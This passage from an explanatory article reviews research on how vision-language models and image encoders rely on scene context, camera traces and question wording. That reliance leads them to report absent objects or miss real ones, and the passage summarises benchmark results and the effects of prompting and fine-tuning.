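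| Water alone is enough for "boat" | Pixels from the water keep the label | Show the network real photographs of empty lakes |
| The network needs water to recognise boats | Little or no relevance falls on the boat | Show it boats on gravel |

The replacements need the same controls as in the earlier experiments, including an edit of the same size that keeps the water. Measuring the features before and after the edit would connect the two kinds of evidence. If replacing the water with gravel changes the snake's label from "boat" to "snake" and also lowers the supposed ripple feature's activation, the water may affect the label through that feature. If the label changes but the activation doesn't, the water must affect the label through something else, even if the feature's heatmap highlighted the lake brightly.

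## Vision-language models and objects that are not there

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Its image encoder, a network much like the ones in the earlier experiments, turns the picture into lists of numbers, usually one for each patch. A language model then combines these lists with the question and produces an answer piece by piece, choosing each from a vocabulary of many thousands. A vision-language model can name an anaconda, which has no ImageNet label, or mention a snake and a jetty in the same sentence.

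The language model has also learned from text, so it may associate lakes with boats without having seen either. A lake can therefore cause an error at two stages. The encoder might turn the swimming snake into numbers that resemble those for a boat, or it might represent the snake accurately and the language model might still answer "boat" because boats are common on lakes.

### Three questions about the same snake

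The wording of the question affects which errors can occur. "What animal is this?" practically rules out "boat". If the question simply removed "boat" from the toy classifier's list, the probability of the other wrong label, "duck", would rise from 36% to 69% on the lake, and "snake" would get the remaining 31%.

The question "Is there a boat?" suggests an object that the model might never have mentioned. A classifier has to choose between the labels "snake" and "boat", but a lake can contain both, so a vision-language model can recognise the snake correctly and still wrongly answer "yes".

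A multiple-choice question with four options limits a vision-language model to a short list of answers. If the options for a photo of a snake in water are snake, boat, duck and turtle, the model may make the same error as the classifier and choose boat or duck. If they are snake, lizard, frog and turtle, the same model will probably answer correctly, and the tester won't learn that it would have chosen boat if that had been an option.

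A simple formula for the yes/no question helps to interpret the experiments:

P("yes") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(o + c + b)))

Here o is the evidence from the part of the picture that might be the object, c is the evidence from the context, and b is the model's general tendency to answer "yes" to that wording. The table uses invented values for the question "Is there a boat?"

| Picture | o | c | "Yes" with b = 0 | "Yes" with b = −1.5 | "Yes" with b = 0 and c cut to a quarter |
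|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake on a lake | −1 | +2 | 73% | 38% | 38% |
| Boat on gravel | +3 | −2 | 73% | 38% | 92% |

Prompt wording that makes the model more cautious stops it from reporting a boat that is not there, but also makes it miss real boats. Reducing the model's reliance on context corrects the false report without causing these misses. Fewer false "yes" answers are therefore good evidence of less reliance on context only if the model still finds real objects in unusual places.

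The wording of the question can have a large effect. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) collected photographs that had led a model to report an absent object, then tried 11 versions of the question. PaliGemma, a small model from Google, answered "yes" for about 87% of its photographs when the question was "Can a … be seen in the image?" but for only about 31% when it was "Is … in the image?", a wording included in its training. Two versions of another model, LLaVA-NeXT, averaged around 80% and varied much less. These rates cover only photographs without the object, so PaliGemma's 31% could reflect either better recognition or a general tendency to answer "no" to that wording.

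### Measuring missed objects and false ones

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) measured how often vision-language models miss an object when its usual context is absent, and how often they report an absent object because the scene suggests it. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs by how confidently it found each cue. The researchers asked the models yes/no questions about the photographs at the two ends of the ranking, once for photographs that contained the object and once for those that didn't.

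The table shows the results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object.

| Model | Real objects found, with cue | Real objects found, without cue | False "yes", with cue | False "yes", without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
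| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent, and reported more objects that were not there when the cue was present. On 100 ImageNet labels, the cue raised the rate of false "yes" answers from 0.2–1.9% to 5–19%. LLaVA's most misleading cue for "bird" was a feeder, much like the feeders that ImageNet classifiers labelled "hummingbird".

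These gaps are larger than those for a typical cue, because the researchers reported only the cue with the largest gap for each model and object. CounterAnimal's choice of extreme backgrounds had a similar effect. Some of the "yes" answers counted as false may have been correct, because COCO's labels miss some objects. The researchers excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls for this reason, but unlabelled objects of other kinds are most likely to appear in the scenes that suggest them.

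Qwen-3.5-9B, released in February 2026, is the newest model in the tests described here. It had the lowest rate of false "yes" answers on COCO with the cue present but the highest on the ImageNet labels, at 18.8%. Hosseini and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures because each model was tested on its own strongest cues. The results don't show how later models behave.

For *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) wrote yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, choosing cases where the scene suggests the wrong answer. In their examples, GPT-5 missed a large train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. For the "yes" questions, they gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in a COCO photograph, then chose a smaller object in it that GPT-5 did not predict. For the "no" questions, they used CLIP to choose an absent object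 whose name closely matched a similar photograph. The test has 1,000 questions of each type.

| Model | Real objects missed | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% | 15% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28% | 18% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18% | 31% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 62% | 8% |

(GPT-5's 13% follows from its overall share of "yes" answers. Another figure in the paper would make it 11%.)

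GLM-4v-9B reported few false objects, but mainly because it rarely answered "yes" to any question. Janus-Pro-7B tended to answer "yes". A test with only one type of question would have made one of these models look far better than it is.

Many of the real objects in ORIC are small, which could explain some of the misses. Li and colleagues compared them with objects of similar size in POPE, an older test with more predictable questions. GPT-5 found 94% of large objects in POPE and 84% in ORIC. For small objects, it found 78% in POPE and 68% in ORIC. Size alone therefore can't explain the difference, although objects in unexpected places may also be partly hidden more often.

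In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues took 50 POPE questions and changed the object named in each but kept the photograph. Accuracy for four models fell from 96–100% to 56–60%, where guessing gives 50%. They argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop because the photographs are the same, but the new objects can be harder to see or rule out. For a photograph of a cow in a field, for example, they changed the object from a truck to a sheep, which looks more like a cow.

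### Searching for false objects

COCO has only 80 kinds of object, so it misses many possible associations. Augustin and colleagues searched a collection of billions of web images for photographs that make a model report one of 380 absent objects. They began with 50 written scenes per object that might suggest it without containing it. They then used these scenes directly as search queries, or first had an image generator turn them into pictures that minimised

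loss = −log P(model answers "yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The first term makes the picture more misleading, and the second keeps the object out of it. The researchers searched for real photographs similar to each query and kept those where the model answered "yes" and the detector's confidence was below 10%. To exclude isolated errors, they then checked whether similar photographs also misled the model.

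The search found over 950,000 photographs for three models. In a hand-checked sample of the photographs found for PaliGemma, 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were unclear. As with ImageNet-A, these photographs don't measure the models' error rates.

PaliGemma mistakenly detected a ptarmigan, a bird that lives in mountains, in photographs of bare mountainsides, an error similar to seeing a duck on an empty lake. The habitat may have caused the error, but several mountains are called Ptarmigan Peak, so PaliGemma may have learned from captions that the word can refer to a mountain. LLaVA-NeXT mistakenly detected a dam in pictures of waterfalls and open water, but also in pictures of cartoon frogs and orange leaves, which have no obvious link to dams.

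Augustin and colleagues also built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from photographs that misled two more models. People checked that the objects were absent, and the researchers added an equal number of photographs containing them. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the models they tested on it, correctly answered "no" for 77% of the photographs without the object and "yes" for 96% of those with it. Larger models weren't consistently better. InternVL2.5 correctly answered "no" for 47% with 8 billion weights, 57% with 26 billion and 50% with 78 billion.

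DASH mainly measures false objects. For missed objects, Augustin and colleagues ran only a small trial, in which the detector worked less well.

### Misleading cues in multiple-choice questions

*MM-SpuBench* (2024), an early test for vision-language models, used four-option questions and covered nine types of misleading cue, including backgrounds, other objects and lighting. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) criticize the test for having models choose the feature that best identifies an object. A model could choose the wrong feature and still use the right one when it identifies the object.

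Their own test, SpuriVerse, starts from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain, which left 194. For each of these, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the cue. With only ten pictures of each kind, a question whose cue had no effect would still pass almost 30% of the time if each model independently got 70% right with or without the cue.

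The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the 124 original questions correctly, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. A score below chance is plausible because each question includes a wrong answer that had already misled GPT-4o. On the generated pictures with the cue, the best score was 51.5%.

Many of these errors differ from calling a snake a boat. In 37% of the questions, the cue is the most noticeable thing in the picture. Another 33% involve things that usually appear together, as when a model answers that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. In one background error, the model describes a person near a lake as wet. The skiing and lake errors resemble false labels caused by the scene, but the model gets an activity or a property wrong instead of naming an absent object. SpuriVerse doesn't measure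 failures caused by missing context, since models did better when the cue was absent.

### The image encoder and the language model

CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA-NeXT, has such associations even without a language model attached. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of CLIP on Waterbirds without training them on it. The smaller version recognised 93% of landbirds on land but only 45% on water, and 92% of waterbirds on water but only 59% on land. It also recognised baby pacifiers over 60 percentage points less often when no baby was in the picture, and usually confused them with water bottles. Later tests on CounterAnimal and composite images also found that CLIP models sometimes fail when the usual context is missing.

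Hosseini and colleagues tested the image encoder of a vision-language model without its language model. They trained simple classifiers on the encoder's features and compared the results for pictures with strong and weak cues. The average gap was about 6 percentage points, close to the 5.9 points for the full Qwen2-VL model on the same labels. The classifiers may have learned some of the association from their own training pictures, but the gap persisted when the researchers varied those pictures.

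The language model matters too. Augustin and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one part, using photographs that had misled other models.

| Part that differs | Version | False "yes" | Correct "yes" on real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Vicuna | 49% | 87% |
| Language model | Mistral | 31% | 83% |
| Language model | Llama 3 | 26% | 81% |
| Image encoder | CLIP | 60% | 83% |
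| Image encoder | SigLIP | 43% | 77% |

Changing either part made a large difference. Some of that difference comes from a general tendency to answer "yes", since the versions with more false "yes" answers also found more real objects. In the formula above, lowering b enough to reduce Vicuna's correct "yes" answers from 87% to 81% would reduce its false ones from 49% to about 38%. The version with Llama 3 had 26% false "yes" answers, so a different b probably isn't the whole explanation.

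Two of the three models used to find the photographs had CLIP as their encoder, which could make CLIP look worse than it is. But CLIP also did worse on the photographs that had misled PaliGemma, which uses SigLIP.

Qwen2-VL answered "yes" to 5.5% of questions about COCO objects in completely black pictures, and Llama-3.2 to 4.0%, while LLaVA never did. A black picture has no scene to mislead the model, so these answers can't come from context. A test using the snake picture should therefore include a black picture, to measure how often the model answers "yes" whatever the picture shows.

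### Changing the prompt

Hosseini and colleagues tried several prompts on photographs chosen for their misleading cues. In one, they asked the model to describe the picture before answering, which might encourage closer inspection. In another, they told it to focus on key details and not be misled by the background.

| Model | Measure | Plain question | Describe first | Avoid background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
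| Qwen2-VL | False "yes", with cue | 9.5% | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | Real objects found, without cue | 91.9% | 82.3% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | False "yes", with cue | 11.0% | 7.6% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | Real objects found, without cue | 84.7% | 84.4% | 87.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | False "yes", with cue | 12.5% | 5.6% | 24.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Real objects found, without cue | 85.2% | 72.0% | 91.2% |

When the models described the picture first, all three reported fewer objects that weren't there. Two of them also missed many more real objects, perhaps because they left small ones out of their descriptions and then relied on the descriptions to answer. Llama-3.2 missed almost no more than before. The warning about the background made all three models report more false objects, and naming the strongest cue in the prompt didn't consistently help either.

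A similar warning worked better for multiple-choice questions. Yang, Lee and colleagues told models to list possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them. Accuracy on the 124 questions rose from 38% to 52% for a Qwen model and from 35% to 50% for Llama-3.2, with little change on ordinary questions. GPT-4o improved from 16% to 42%, but almost any new prompt would probably have helped it, because the researchers had selected questions that it got wrong with the old one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped much less. On ORIC, this request increased Qwen3-VL's false "yes" answers from 15% to 18%.

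### Training on misleading pictures

Fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model, had larger effects than prompting. Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two models on generated pictures with misleading cues, then tested them on cues that were not in the training pictures.

| Model | Misleading questions, before | After | Ordinary questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 41.6% | 80.0% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
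| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 35.2% | 78.4% | 81.2% | 67.2% |

The researchers suggest that the models learned to ignore misleading cues in general. But in these training pictures, the answer the cue suggests is always wrong, so the models may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. That would be a new shortcut and would also explain the drop in performance on ordinary questions. Testing the models on pictures where the cue is present and the obvious answer is right, such as a person with ski poles who is skiing, would distinguish the two explanations. Mixing ordinary questions into the training made the drop smaller but also reduced the gain.

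Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on 600 questions like those in ORIC, rewarding correct answers. False "yes" answers fell from 15% to 10%, while missed objects fell only from 25% to 24%. The training therefore mostly reduced false labels prompted by the scene.

The results of fine-tuning also depend on which pictures containing the object are used. Augustin and colleagues first fine-tuned PaliGemma with web photographs that showed the objects prominently. The model then found 57% of the objects in a separate collection with many small objects, down from 69%. After they added training pictures from that collection, it found 73%. On DASH-B, this second version correctly answered "no" for 46% of the pictures without the object, up from 26%, and "yes" for 90% of the pictures with it, up from 86%.

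In the 2023 CLIP study, Yang, Nushi and colleagues kept most of the model fixed and trained only the layers that connect its picture and text representations, adding penalties to separate the birds from their backgrounds. In the larger model, accuracy for the worst group rose from 34.0% to 90.5%, but fine-tuning without the penalties reached 89.7%. In the smaller model, both methods reached about 77%, and average accuracy fell. The penalties mainly improved the heatmaps, which are weak evidence about what a model relies on.

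### Traces of the camera

Image encoders also respond to cues that people can barely see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that the numbers an encoder produces contain information about the camera, the exposure, and the settings used for JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller. These traces can become shortcuts because people photograph different things in different ways. For example, football photographs tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

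To test whether training causes this sensitivity, the researchers assigned each ImageNet label one of 22 JPEG settings. They trained networks on versions of ImageNet that differed in how often a picture had its label's setting. The stronger the link between label and setting, the more the network's recognition depended on JPEG traces. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same link. The network also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, although the researchers had changed only the JPEG settings.

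The natural link between subject and camera settings in ImageNet is much weaker, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and weak artificial links caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The researchers also trained CLIP-style models on web photographs with weaker or stronger links, and stronger links again made recognition depend more on the camera. Blurring, recolouring and removing colour during ImageNet training reduced this sensitivity to the camera. These experiments tested encoders, not the answers of complete vision-language models.

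A tester who pastes the snake onto gravel should therefore save the edited picture and its control with the same JPEG settings. Photographing the snake and the boats with the same camera would prevent another possible shortcut. People on holiday often photograph boats with their phones, so a model might associate traces of a phone camera with boats.
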